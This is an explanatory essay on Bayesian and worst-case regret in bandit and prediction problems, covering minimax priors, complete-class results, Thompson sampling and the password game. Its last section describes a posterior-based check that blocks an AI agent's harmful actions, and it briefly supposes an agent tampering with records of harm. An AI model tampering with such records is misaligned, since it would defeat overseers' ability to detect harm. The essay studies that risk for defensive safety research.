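If a Bayes-optimal policy has the same regret in every environment, it is a minimax policy, which gives a simple way to recognise the right mixture. Any other policy's worst regret is at least its average regret under the prior. That average is at least the Bayes-optimal policy's average, which equals the Bayes-optimal policy's worst regret because its regret is the same everywhere. The mixture of A and C meets this condition, with regret 32/9 in both environments, but A does not, with regrets of 0 and 8.

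For small problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues find the least favourable prior by repeatedly shrinking the set of candidates. They take a prior near the centre of the set, compute its Bayes-optimal policy and find that policy's regret in each environment. They then discard every prior under which the policy would have a lower average regret than under the prior they tried. In the table, an even prior makes C optimal, and C has more regret in environment 1, so they could discard every p below 0.5. If they tried 0.75 next, A would be optimal, and A has more regret in environment 2, so they could also discard every p above 0.75. With high probability each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume, so 20 such cuts leave at most about 0.03 per cent of the original set. Computing the Bayes-optimal policies takes the most computation, and they could do it exactly because their test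 problems lasted only five steps.

### Worst-case bounds from Bayesian proofs

The equality is most useful when the worst case is hard to analyse directly. To bound the minimax regret, it's enough to show that for every prior, some policy's average regret is within the bound. The policy can depend on the prior, so the proof can treat the prior as known and use Bayes' rule.

Bubeck, Koren and colleagues (2015), in *Bandit Convex Optimization*, used this approach on a problem that had been open for a decade. In each of T rounds, a player picks a number between 0 and 1 and incurs a loss given by a convex (bowl-shaped) function. An adversary chooses the functions before the game begins and can use a different one each round. The player sees only the loss at the chosen point. Regret here is the player's total loss minus that of the best fixed point in hindsight, which is a weaker benchmark than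 a policy that knew the whole sequence.

The best lower bound grew as √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best published upper bound grew as T^(5/6), which is 100,000. A simple argument that divides the interval into a grid gives an upper bound of T^(2/3), which is 10,000. Bubeck and colleagues proved that √T is the right rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

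In their version of the game, nature's strategy is a prior over whole sequences of functions, so the losses in different rounds can depend on each other in any way. Against a known prior, they used a variant of posterior sampling and compared the regret in each round with how much the player learned about the best point. There is only so much to learn, since a player choosing among K grid points starts with at most log K of uncertainty about which is best. If the regret in a round is never more than c times the square root of their measure of what the player learns, the total regret is at most

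c √(½ T log K)

For posterior sampling on K unrelated points, the standard bound has c = √K. With 1,000 points and a million rounds, the square root in the formula is about 1,860, so the regret bound would be nearly 59,000.

Convexity allows a much smaller c. Without it, nature could assign a loss of 1 to every point except one secret point with a loss of 0. The player would almost surely never find that point, so the regret would be T. This can't happen with convex functions, because lowering the value at one point far enough changes the function over a wide stretch around it. Bubeck and colleagues measured how large that change must be and used the result to find a strategy whose c grows only as a power of log K.

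Dylan Foster and colleagues greatly generalised this trade-off between regret and information in 2021. *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* (Xu and Zeevi, 2023) describes the measure Foster's group introduced, the decision-estimation coefficient, which applies to bandits and many reinforcement-learning problems. The agent starts with a reference model of the environment and chooses how to randomise over its actions. Nature then picks the true model. The score is the agent's expected regret minus a multiple of how far the true model's observations differ from the reference model's. If the coefficient is small, any environment that causes a lot of regret also produces observations that help the agent identify it. The coefficient appears in both lower and upper bounds. A slightly stronger version, which measures the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence (the expected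 logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities), is never larger than a bound based on the Bayesian comparison of regret and information, so Bayesian calculations can bound a worst-case quantity here too.

Min and Russo apply the equality to environments in which the best action keeps changing. They first bound the average regret for randomly changing environments, then let an adversary choose the changes, provided that the best action switches on at most a fraction S of the steps. If the reward is a linear function of a d-dimensional description of the action, some policy keeps the regret per step to about √(dS), up to logarithmic factors. Regret here is measured against the best action at each step, which is a stricter benchmark than the best fixed action.

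They also point out that the method is limited because it shows that a level of performance is possible without producing an algorithm that achieves it. The Bayesian analysis gives a separate policy for each prior, but an agent facing an adversary has no prior to use. Finding the least favourable prior could mean searching through distributions over whole sequences of environments. Even if someone found it, the Bayes-optimal policy they computed might be as bad in the worst case as action A.

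### Recovering an algorithm

Xu and Zeevi avoid both obstacles by replacing the single prior over whole sequences with a new worst-case belief in each round and adding a penalty that gives the agent a unique best response.

The table again shows why a penalty helps. If we leave out B and let q be the probability of playing C, the Bayesian regret is 8(1 − p) + q(9p − 5). This is linear in q, so the best q is 0 or 1 except at p = 5/9, where every q is equally good. Adding a penalty of 0.1q² gives each p a single best q, which changes continuously with p. The least favourable prior moves from p ≈ 0.556 to p ≈ 0.536, and the only best response to it is q = 8/9, which is the minimax mixture.

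Xu and Zeevi prove more generally that if the penalised regret is strongly convex in the agent's choice (it curves upwards at some minimum rate) and concave in nature's choice, the best response to the least favourable belief is minimax for the penalised game. The penalty may change the policy in larger problems, but a penalty that always lies between 0 and 0.1 can raise the worst-case regret by at most 0.1.

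Their own penalty uses information. The algorithm keeps a running distribution over which action is best. In each round, it looks for a belief about the environment and its best action that maximises

expected regret − (1/η) × information gained − (1/η) × distance from the running distribution

where η is a learning rate and Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the last two terms. The regret term makes the belief pessimistic. The information term rules out beliefs under which the agent would soon find the best action, and the distance term keeps the new belief close to what earlier rounds have taught. In the simplest version, the agent samples an action from its running distribution, observes the result and applies Bayes' rule to the new belief. The updated probabilities of each action being best become the next running distribution, and the agent discards the rest of the belief.

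The regret bound takes only a few steps. Suppose there are N actions and the running distribution starts out uniform. The logarithm of the probability it gives to any particular action can then rise by at most log N over the whole run. In each round, the expected regret against that action is at most the maximised quantity above plus 1/η times the expected rise in this logarithm. Summing over rounds gives

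regret ≤ (log N)/η + the sum of the maximised quantities

In Xu and Zeevi's second version, the agent also chooses how to randomise to make the maximised quantity as small as possible. That quantity is then at most ηG/4, where G bounds the squared regret per unit of information. Setting η to 2√(log N / (GT)) gives a total of at most √(GT log N). This bound is no worse than the one for a Bayesian algorithm that knows the true prior.

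In the d-dimensional version of the convex problem, their algorithm has a regret of about d^2.5 √T, up to logarithms, which matches the best rate from non-constructive proofs. Its running time is polynomial in T and e^d, which is manageable for d = 10, where e^d is about 22,000, but infeasible for d = 50, where e^d exceeds 10^21. An earlier algorithm by Tor Lattimore and András György achieved the same rate, but it required a search through an abstract space of functions that nobody knew how to carry out in practice.

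The agent in this construction applies Bayes' rule in every round, but each time it rebuilds its beliefs to be as unfavourable as the penalty allows. These beliefs aren't estimates of what the environment is probably like, and the guarantee holds even if none of them is accurate.

### Predicting a coin of unknown bias

The equality is especially exact under log loss. Suppose an agent only has to predict data, and its loss, measured in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. Its predictions don't influence the data, so each environment μ is a distribution P_μ over the possible data X. If the agent predicts with a distribution Q, its regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P_μ ‖ Q), which is its expected extra loss compared with someone who knew μ.

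Given a prior β, let P_β be the mixture of all the environments' distributions, weighted by the prior. The Bayesian regret then splits into two parts:

L(Q, β) = I(μ; X) + D(P_β ‖ Q)

I(μ; X) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the data are expected to reveal about the environment. It doesn't depend on Q, and the other term is zero only when Q = P_β. So the mixture is the unique Bayes-optimal policy, and its Bayesian regret is the mutual information. Combined with the minimax theorem, this gives

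minimax regret = max over β of I(μ; X)

*The Universality Lens* (Feder, Urbanke and Fogel, 2025) calls the value on the right the capacity of the class and cites Robert Gallager's 1979 work for this interpretation. This value is also the most information a sender could transmit by choosing which μ generates the data. Information theorists call the equality the redundancy-capacity theorem. Each prior has only one best response, so a tie like the one between A and C cannot occur, and the mixture for the least favourable prior is itself the minimax policy.

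For a single toss of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, the minimax forecast is a 50 per cent chance of heads. Its largest regret is 1 bit, which occurs when the coin always lands heads or always lands tails. Any other forecast has a larger regret for one of these two coins. The least favourable prior gives each of them a probability of one half, and the toss then provides 1 bit of information about which coin it is.

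With two tosses, the least favourable prior changes. It gives 15/34 (about 44 per cent) to the coin that always lands heads, the same to the one that always lands tails, and 2/17 (about 12 per cent) to a fair coin. The mixture gives a probability of 8/17 to two heads, 8/17 to two tails, and 1/34 to each mixed order. For a coin that always lands heads, the regret is −log₂(8/17), or about 1.087 bits. For a coin with probability θ of heads it is

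1.087 + 8θ(1 − θ) − 2h(θ)

where h(θ) is the entropy of one toss in bits. Since h(θ) is never less than 4θ(1 − θ), the regret never exceeds 1.087, and it reaches that figure at θ = 0, ½ and 1, the three coins in the prior. The worst-case regret and the Bayesian regret therefore agree.

A Bayesian with a uniform prior over biases would give two heads a probability of 1/3. Its Bayesian regret under that prior is only about 0.48 bits, but its worst-case regret is 1.58 bits.

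The minimax regret rises by half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles, to about 4.6 bits for 1,000 tosses and 9.6 for a million. Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron showed in 1994 that Jeffreys' prior, a smooth distribution, is least favourable in the limit of many tosses. For a coin, its density is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). But the mixture for this prior is not quite minimax. If the coin always lands heads, the mixture's regret after 1,000 tosses is about 5.8 bits, 1.2 more than the minimax value, and the excess doesn't shrink with more tosses. Qun Xie and Barron later removed this excess by putting extra weight near θ = 0 and θ = 1.

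Feder and colleagues note that the capacity is usually too large to give a useful bound for very large classes, such as everything a deep neural network could represent. They instead use bounds that have a single fixed prior and depend on the true model.

### Which policies are Bayes-optimal for some prior?

The minimax theorem concerns one special policy, while Wald's complete class theorem covers every policy that isn't dominated. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For example, suppose a forecaster facing a coin of unknown bias announces a 90 per cent chance of heads on the first toss and 10 per cent on the second. Whatever the bias, the expected log loss is 3.47 bits, compared with 2 bits for announcing 50 per cent both times. The original forecasts can't be optimal under any prior, because the alternative has a lower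 loss in every environment and so a lower average.

In *Complete Class*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski explains the theorem for finitely many environments and actions. A policy that is Bayes-optimal for a prior with some weight on every environment is undominated, because any policy that dominated it would have a better average. Conversely, every undominated policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The proof uses a separating surface, as the proof of the minimax theorem does, but here the surface separates what the available policies can achieve from everything that would improve on the chosen policy. The slope of the surface again gives the prior.

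Randomisation also affects which actions are dominated. Demski's example has two environments and four actions. Three of the actions give rewards of (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in the two environments, and each of them dominates the fourth. No single action dominates (2, 2), yet it isn't optimal under any prior. Choosing between (1, 10) and (10, 1) by tossing a fair coin gives an average reward of 5.5 in each environment, so this mixture dominates (2, 2).

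Demski originally claimed that the prior could always give weight to every environment. A commenter replied with a forecaster, scored by squared error, who always gives heads a probability of 0. No other forecast is as good if the coin always lands tails, so the policy is undominated. But anyone who gave some weight to a coin that can land heads would forecast a higher probability. Demski accepted the correction and suspected that the original claim still held with finitely many actions. It does, by a theorem that Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell published in 1953. A dominated policy can also be Bayes-optimal if the prior gives no weight to some environments. For example, an action that yields 10 in environment 1 and −5 in environment 2 would be Bayes-optimal for someone certain of environment 1, although A dominates it.

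Demski regards the theorem as a better foundation for Bayesian decision theory than arguments about hypothetical bets, because it identifies a change that would help the agent whatever the true environment is. The theorem also doesn't require assuming that the agent has probabilities. One can treat measurement error as part of the environment, so that each environment fixes what the agent observes, and use physical coins for randomisation. Manski dismissed complete-class reasoning, but Demski thinks it answers Manski's main concern, which is how well a decision rule performs in the choice at hand.

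Another commenter objected that the theorem offers a rationalisation, since anyone who has an undominated policy can then find weights that make it optimal, though the agent may have reached the policy in a different way. Demski largely agreed. The mathematics doesn't require the weights to represent beliefs. If we replace the environments with people and regret with each person's losses, the same proof shows that any collective decision that can't be improved for one person without harming another maximises some weighted sum of their interests, where the weights are how much each person's interests count, not probabilities.

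Least favourable priors depend on the task. The prior for one toss of a coin gives no weight to a fair coin, while the prior for two tosses gives it 12 per cent. Suppose an agent with the one-toss prior sees heads and then learns that there will be another toss. After updating, it is certain of heads, so its loss is infinite if the second toss lands tails. An agent that expected two tosses from the start would give heads a probability of 16/17 on the second toss, or about 94 per cent.

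Kleine Buening and colleagues found a similar dependence in bandits. For two levers and a discount factor of 0.9, the least favourable prior for each lever's payout rate was close to uniform, with slightly more weight near 0 and 1. Raising the discount factor or adding levers concentrated the prior around one half. It would be strange for someone's opinion of a slot machine to depend on how long they planned to play. A minimax agent can therefore count as a Bayesian for each horizon without having a stable opinion about its environment.

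### Regret over a set of priors

An agent may know something about which environments are likely without being able to settle on one prior. Vinayak Pathak suggested, in a discussion of Kosoy's work, measuring regret over a credal set, a closed convex set C of priors. The natural measure is the highest Bayesian regret that any prior in the set gives the policy:

regret over C = max over β in C of L(π, β)

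An agent's regret over a set of priors C is its highest expected regret under any prior in C. This is Bayesian regret if C contains a single prior, and worst-case regret if C contains every prior, since a prior can put all its weight on the worst environment. For a finite hypothesis class, the minimax theorem also applies to sets between these two extremes, so the lowest regret an agent can guarantee over C equals the highest Bayes-optimal regret of any prior in C.

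The table of three actions gives these results:

| Priors allowed for environment 1 | Best policy | Regret over the set | Regret in the worst environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | C | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | C | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | A | 2.4 | 8 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | C with probability 8/9, otherwise A | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| 0 to 1 | C with probability 8/9, otherwise A | 3.56 | 3.56 |

The width of the set matters less than whether it contains the least favourable prior. The range from 0.5 to 0.6 contains 5/9 in its interior, so it leads to the same policy as complete ignorance. The range from 0.7 to 0.9 is twice as wide but leads to A, because an agent sure that environment 1 has a probability of at least 0.7 can accept a regret of 8 in the other environment.

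Pathak wondered whether this was what Kosoy meant by "infra-Bayes-regret", and asked what results were known for it. Infra-Bayesianism also uses credal sets, but it treats each set as a single hypothesis, and the agent judges it by the reward under its worst member rather than by regret.

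## Does doing well on average imply doing well in each environment?

The minimax theorem relates the worst case to the average under the least favourable prior. Most Bayesian agents have a different prior, which their designers chose because it seemed sensible or made the calculations easier. Such an agent can have low Bayesian regret but high regret in the environment it faces. How high depends mainly on that environment's prior weight.

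### Dividing by the prior weight

Regret is never negative, because U⋆(μ) is the most that any policy can expect in μ. Bayesian regret is therefore a sum of terms that are all at least zero, and no single term can exceed the total:

β(μ) R(π, μ) ≤ L(π, β)

Dividing by the weight gives a bound for each environment:

R(π, μ) ≤ L(π, β) / β(μ)

An agent's regret in an environment with a prior probability of one half is at most twice its Bayesian regret. If the prior probability is 2^(−20), the upper bound rises to 1,048,576 times the Bayesian regret.

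A Bayes-optimal agent can lose that much. Suppose there are two environments and two levers. The first lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 in environment μ and 0 in the other. The agent can learn which environment it is in by pulling the second lever once. It loses 0.5 on that pull if the environment isn't μ, but if it never pulls the lever, it loses 0.5 per step in μ. With a prior of 2^(−20) on μ, testing the lever raises expected total reward only if the horizon is longer than 1,048,575 steps. With a horizon of one million steps, the Bayes-optimal agent therefore never pulls the second lever. Its Bayesian regret is about 0.48, and its regret in μ is 500,000.

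For a finite class, this conversion preserves the bound's dependence on the horizon T. With N environments and a uniform prior, the worst-case regret is at most N times the Bayesian regret, so if the Bayesian bound grows as √T, the worst-case bound does too, with a constant N times as large. In an infinite class, the prior weights must sum to 1, so some are arbitrarily small and no single constant works for every environment.

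### Learning every environment in a countable class

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, David Matolcsi gives two theorems about what remains true for infinite classes. Both assume that the class is countable, meaning its members can be listed one after another, and that the prior gives every member nonzero weight. Regret is normalised so that it stays below a fixed limit b whatever the horizon.

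The first theorem concerns a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ. Their Bayesian regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1 if and only if their regret goes to zero in every environment in the class. The division above proves that the first condition implies the second, because β(μ) stays fixed while the Bayesian regret shrinks, so the regret in μ has to shrink too.

For the other direction, choose finitely many environments that together hold all but a fraction ε/(2b) of the prior weight. Regret goes to zero in each of them, and because there are finitely many, it is below ε/2 in all of them once γ is large enough. The remaining environments add at most their total weight times b, which is ε/2, so the Bayesian regret is below ε.

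According to the second theorem, Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable class. If a class is learnable, some family of policies has vanishing regret in every environment, so that family's Bayesian regret vanishes by the first theorem. The Bayes-optimal policies have Bayesian regret at least as low, so theirs vanishes too. By the other direction of the first theorem, their regret then vanishes in every environment.

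A Bayesian agent can therefore meet Kosoy's demand for a guarantee in each environment if the class is learnable. Its prior needn't be accurate, because two agents with very different priors will both learn the class as long as neither gives any environment zero weight.

But neither theorem gives a rate. In the earlier game, environment n gives a reward of 1 for naming a number of at least n. If the agent names 1 in the first round, 2 in the second and so on, it fails for the first n − 1 rounds in environment n and succeeds from then on, so it learns every environment. If environment n has a prior probability of 2^(−n), the agent's Bayesian regret never exceeds 1, however long the game lasts. After 1,000 rounds, though, its regret is 10 in environment 11 and 1,000 in environment 5,000. However many rounds it plays, there are environments in which it hasn't yet received any reward, so its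 worst-case regret remains 1 per round.

Matolcsi gives a related construction for learning a countable class when every finite subset of it is learnable. The agent prepares for more and more environments as its time frame lengthens, eventually including every one in the class.

### Why prediction costs only 20 bits

An agent that only predicts, and whose loss is log loss, pays far less for a small prior weight. Its Bayes-optimal forecast is the mixture P_β, which includes the true distribution P_μ as one of its terms. For every possible sequence of data x,

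P_β(x) = Σ β(ν) P_ν(x) ≥ β(μ) P_μ(x)

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ P_β(x) ≤ −log₂ P_μ(x) + log₂(1/β(μ))

The left side is the agent's total loss, and the first term on the right is the loss of someone who knew μ. If μ has a prior of 2^(−20), the agent loses at most 20 bits more than that person over the whole sequence. Over a million symbols, this is at most 0.00002 bits per symbol. The bound holds for every sequence, not only on average.

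Bayes' rule explains why the cost is a logarithm. Writing β(μ | x) for the posterior weight of μ after the data x, the agent's excess loss is exactly

log₂( β(μ | x) / β(μ) )

So an agent that is 5 bits behind has already multiplied the weight of μ by 32. Starting from 2^(−20), the weight can double only 20 times before it reaches 1. With the two levers, by contrast, the agent loses 0.5 per step in μ without getting any evidence that it is losing.

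Ray Solomonoff used this reasoning for sequence prediction with a prior that weights each computable distribution by about 2^(−K(μ)), the same kind of prior that AIXI has. The total excess loss is then at most about K(μ) bits. In 1978 he turned this into a bound on the prediction errors themselves. For binary sequences, if e_t is the gap between the predicted and true probabilities at step t, then

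Σ E[e_t²] ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2

For K(μ) = 20, the right side is about 6.9, so the expected number of steps on which the prediction is off by 0.1 or more is at most 693, even if the sequence never ends. An agent like AIXI can have this guarantee for its predictions about the results of actions it takes and still learn nothing about the results of actions it avoids.

### When single environments have no weight

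Dividing Bayesian regret by an environment's prior probability gives no bound for many ordinary classes of environments. If a coin's bias has a uniform prior from 0 to 1, every exact bias has a probability of zero. A policy could fail completely when the bias is exactly 0.5 and still have a Bayesian regret of zero. For such classes, vanishing Bayesian regret therefore doesn't imply vanishing regret in every environment.

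For log loss, Feder and colleagues replace the weight of the true model with the weight of all the models close to it. Let w(ε) be the prior weight of the models whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is at most ε² per symbol. Then the expected total regret after n symbols is at most

nε² + log₂(1/w(ε))

The proof keeps only the nearby models in the mixture, which can only lower the probability the mixture gives to the data. The first term is the extra loss from predicting with neighbours of the truth instead of the truth itself, and the second is the extra loss from putting prior weight outside the neighbourhood. A larger neighbourhood raises the first term and lowers the second, and the bound holds for whichever size makes their sum smallest.

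For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and a uniform prior over biases, the neighbourhood that gives the tightest regret bound runs from about 0.484 to 0.516. It has 3.2 per cent of the prior weight, which contributes 5 bits to the bound. The mismatch between these biases and the true one adds at most 0.7 bits, making the total 5.7. The bound keeps growing with the number of tosses, at the same rate as the minimax regret, whereas with a countable class it would stop at a fixed number of bits.

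Feder and colleagues bound the regret for each model separately because an average over the prior mixes models that are easy to learn with models that are hard to learn. In a large neural network, many parameter settings produce almost the same predictions, so the neighbourhood of a simple model can have a lot of prior weight, which makes the model easy to learn. In linear classes, all models have roughly the same prior weight, so none is especially easy to learn.

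The neighbours have to be close in Kullback–Leibler divergence. David Freedman showed in 1963 that when a single observation can have infinitely many values, the posterior can settle on a false distribution even if the prior gives weight to every neighbourhood of the truth, as defined by a weaker kind of closeness. But *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* shows that, however large the class of distributions, for any given predictor there is a Bayesian one that matches it to within a term of order log n on every distribution in the class. A suitable prior therefore always exists, though it still has to be found.

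### A password that takes ten million key presses

Prediction under log loss is easier partly because the predictor sees the data whatever it forecasts. An agent that acts may have to search for its evidence, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example in which the search is extremely long even though the agent can undo every mistake. A terminal has a secret password p of n + 1 binary digits. The agent can press 0 or 1, and the state is the string it has typed so far, starting from the empty string.

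- If the string s has fewer than n digits, pressing i extends it to si.
- If s has n digits, pressing i completes the attempt. The agent moves to a success state ⊤ if si = p, and otherwise goes back to the empty string.
- In ⊤, pressing 0 keeps the agent there and pressing 1 restarts the game.

The reward is 1 in ⊤ and 0 everywhere else. For example, if n = 2 and the password is 101, pressing 1, 0, 1 leads to ⊤, and pressing 1, 0, 0 leads back to the start.

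This environment is simple by two natural measures. Its description consists of a few fixed rules and the digits of the password, so the description length K is about n bits. Its diameter τ, the longest time an informed agent needs to get from one state to another, is also small. Kosoy gives it as n + 1, the number of presses from the empty string to ⊤. An agent that has already typed a wrong first digit needs 2n + 1 presses, because it must finish the failed attempt first, but this doesn't affect the argument.

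Learning is slow because a failed attempt rules out only one password. With 20 digits there are 1,048,576 passwords, so the agent needs about 524,000 attempts on average. At 20 presses per attempt, that is about 10.5 million presses. An agent that knew the password would reach ⊤ after 20.

Kosoy uses the game to refute a regret bound that would otherwise seem reasonable:

regret ≤ Õ(K^α τ^β T^δ), for constants α, β and δ with δ < 1

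The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Suppose the agent has T = 2^n presses. It can complete at most 2^n/(n + 1) attempts, so when n is large it has almost certainly not found the password, and its regret is close to 2^n. The proposed bound is a power of n times 2^(δn), which is much smaller for large n whatever the exponents. With α = β = 1, δ = ½ and n = 40, and ignoring what Õ hides, the bound would be about 3.4 billion, while the actual regret is about 1.1 trillion.

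Averaging doesn't help, since Bayesian regret under a uniform prior over passwords is just as large. Kosoy mentions that one could accept a factor of 2^K in regret bounds. Dividing by an environment's prior weight under a simplicity prior gives the same factor.

The same game is easy for a predictor that starts with a uniform prior over the 20-digit passwords and only forecasts whether each new attempt will succeed. Its loss on the first failure is about 0.0000014 bits, because it assigned failure a probability close to 1. By the time an attempt succeeds, its losses add up to exactly 20 bits, whichever attempt that is. An agent that has to find the password itself needs ten million key presses to learn the same fact.

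### Thompson sampling and the information ratio

A result about bandit problems gave some support to Kosoy's hope for a bound based on description length. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy had shown that regret in these problems depends on the square root of the amount of information the agent has to learn. They studied Thompson sampling, the standard form of posterior sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. In each round, the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, takes the best action for that environment, observes the result and updates its posterior.

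Russo and Van Roy compare regret with information, as the proof for convex losses did. Their information ratio is

Γ_t = (expected regret in round t)² / g_t

where g_t is the expected information that round t provides about which action is best. The expected regret in the round is then √(Γ_t g_t). If Γ_t never exceeds Γ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the total by √(ΓT Σ g_t). The sum of the g_t is at most H, the entropy of the best action under the prior. This gives

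Bayesian regret ≤ √(ΓHT)

With A levers that give rewards between 0 and 1, Γ is at most A/2 if we measure information in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). For two levers, 10,000 rounds and an even prior, H is 0.693 and the bound is about 83.

A more confident prior lowers this bound. If the agent starts out 99 per cent sure that the left lever is better, H falls to 0.056 and the bound to about 24. But dividing by the prior weight of 0.01 gives a bound of about 2,370 for the environment in which the right lever is better. Always pulling the wrong lever in the earlier example, with payouts of 0.6 and 0.4, gave a regret of only 2,000, so the bound guarantees nothing there.

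The password game is consistent with Russo and Van Roy's theorem. If we treat each complete 20-digit password as a lever, the entropy is only 20 bits, but there are a million levers and most attempts reveal almost nothing, so the bound on Γ is 2^19. The resulting regret bound is worse than the trivial bound of 1 per attempt until the agent has made about 7.3 million attempts.

Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, removed the entropy from the bound. With K levers and n rounds, they proved that the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling is at most 14√(nK) for every prior, and that for some prior every algorithm has Bayesian regret of at least √(nK)/20. The upper bound still applies only to regret averaged over the agent's own prior. They also showed that if the prior fixes the average reward of the best lever and sets a minimum gap to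 the others, the regret of Thompson sampling stays below a constant however many rounds it plays.

### Bayesian bounds with no worst-case counterpart

A worst-case bound for a different algorithm can also be used to bound the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling. *Scalable Policy Maximization Under Network Interference* (2025) first bounds the regret of a UCB-style algorithm in every environment, then averages that bound over the prior and uses a result of Russo and Van Roy to transfer the average to Thompson sampling. The worst-case bound still applies only to the UCB-style algorithm.

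The transfer works because, given the history so far, the action that Thompson sampling draws and the truly best action have the same probability distribution. Let B_t(a) be the upper confidence bound that a UCB algorithm would compute for action a, and let f(a) be the action's true average reward. Since B_t depends only on the history, its expected value is the same for the chosen action a_t as for the best action a⋆. The expected regret in the round is therefore

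E[f(a⋆) − B_t(a⋆)] + E[B_t(a_t) − f(a_t)]

The first term is at most about zero, because the upper bounds rarely fall below the true values. The second is the width of the confidence interval for the chosen action, which shrinks as the agent repeats that action. In one fixed environment, however, the best action isn't random, so the two distributions differ and the argument no longer applies.

For ordinary bandits, other proofs bound Thompson sampling's regret in every environment. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives a worst-case bound of order √(NT ln T) for N levers and T rounds, only a factor of √(ln T) above the best possible rate.

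Linear bandits, in which the average reward depends linearly on a d-dimensional description of the action, are harder. The Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling grows like d√T, up to logarithms. The general worst-case bounds grow like d^1.5 √T, ten times as much for d = 100, and are for a modified algorithm that samples from a distribution wider than the true posterior. *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* (2016) uses the extra width to ensure a constant probability that the agent draws an optimistic environment, one whose highest average reward is at least that of the true environment. The proof requires this property and gives a regret bound for any sampling rule that has it, Bayesian or not. Without the widening, the regret of Thompson sampling grows linearly in some linear problems for a time exponential in d.

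Another modified version of Thompson sampling has the best possible worst-case regret, up to a constant, according to *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020). The paper also cites a result that when the posterior is only approximated, even a constant error, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions, can make regret linear.

A different failure occurs when regret is measured against the best fixed action, because an agent can beat that benchmark by switching at the right time. Suppose the left lever pays 1 and the right lever pays 0 in each of the first 500 rounds. For the next 500 rounds, the payoffs swap in environment X and stay the same in environment Y. An agent that switches to the right lever after round 500 earns 1,000 in X, where the best fixed lever earns 500, so its regret is −500. In Y its regret is +500. Under an even prior its average regret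 is zero. Dividing that average by the prior weight of Y gives zero, which is not a valid bound on the agent's regret in Y because the regret in X is negative.

Thompson sampling can also do well on average but badly on individual runs. *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2019) proves that, for some priors, its regret is linear in T on a constant fraction of runs, offset by runs with large negative regret. Some other algorithms keep regret low with high probability and don't need a prior.

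### Using a posterior to limit the chance of harm

A Bayesian agent can also get a guarantee about the true environment without bounding its regret. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, want a check before each action that blocks the action if harm is too likely under the true theory of the world, which nobody knows.

Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, where one member is right but we don't know which. A majority vote fails if the right member is in the minority. Listening to whoever predicts the most harm is safe, but then one member with an absurd theory could block everything. They therefore use the posterior to decide whose warnings count.

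Their main tool is a limit on how far the data can lower the posterior weight of the true theory. By Bayes' rule, this weight is the theory's prior weight multiplied by P_μ(x)/P_β(x), the ratio whose logarithm gave the excess log loss. Under the true theory, the inverse of the posterior weight does not increase on average from one observation to the next. A positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. For example, if the prior weight is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the posterior weight has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.0005.

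The simplest harm bound again divides by the prior. It is the largest product, across all theories, of a theory's posterior weight and the chance of harm it predicts, divided by δ times the prior weight of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound is at least as high as the true chance of harm at every step. But it may well exceed 1, in which case it is useless.

A better bound comes from ranking the theories from most to least probable and keeping each one whose posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept. When it is, the true chance of harm is at most the highest chance predicted by any of the kept theories.

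For example, suppose the agent is considering an action, with δ = 0.05, α = 0.0004 and a prior of at least 0.01 on every theory.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.0499 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |

The posterior average is about 0.016, so an agent that averaged would allow the action under a limit of 0.1. The list of plausible theories contains the first three and gives a bound of 0.3, so the cautious agent blocks the action. The simpler bound, which divides by 0.0005, is about 30. Listing the plausible theories and then taking the worst combines the two criteria, because Bayes' rule determines which environments count and the agent prepares for the worst of those.

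These bounds require a countable set of theories that includes the true one with positive prior weight. To choose α, the designers must also know how small that weight might be. The bounds allow observations to depend on one another and on the agent's actions. If the observations are instead independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two theories are identical, the posterior converges to the true theory. The theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm then eventually gives a valid bound without any division, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes. The convergence proof fails for uncountable sets because a result that holds with probability 1 under the prior can still fail for any particular theory of weight zero.

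The posterior also can't distinguish between theories that make the same predictions. One theory might be that the data show when harm occurs, and another that they show when someone records harm. As long as the recording works, no observation favours either. If α is small enough, both probably stay on the list. The agent could then avoid a first act of tampering with the records, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

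Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a ten-lever bandit that explodes and ends the episode when a reward exceeds a set level. The agent started with a uniform prior over 1,024 possible reward rules and played for at most 25 steps. A 95 per cent guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the check blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. When an action's true chance of harm was one half, a large α usually led to an underestimate of that chance.

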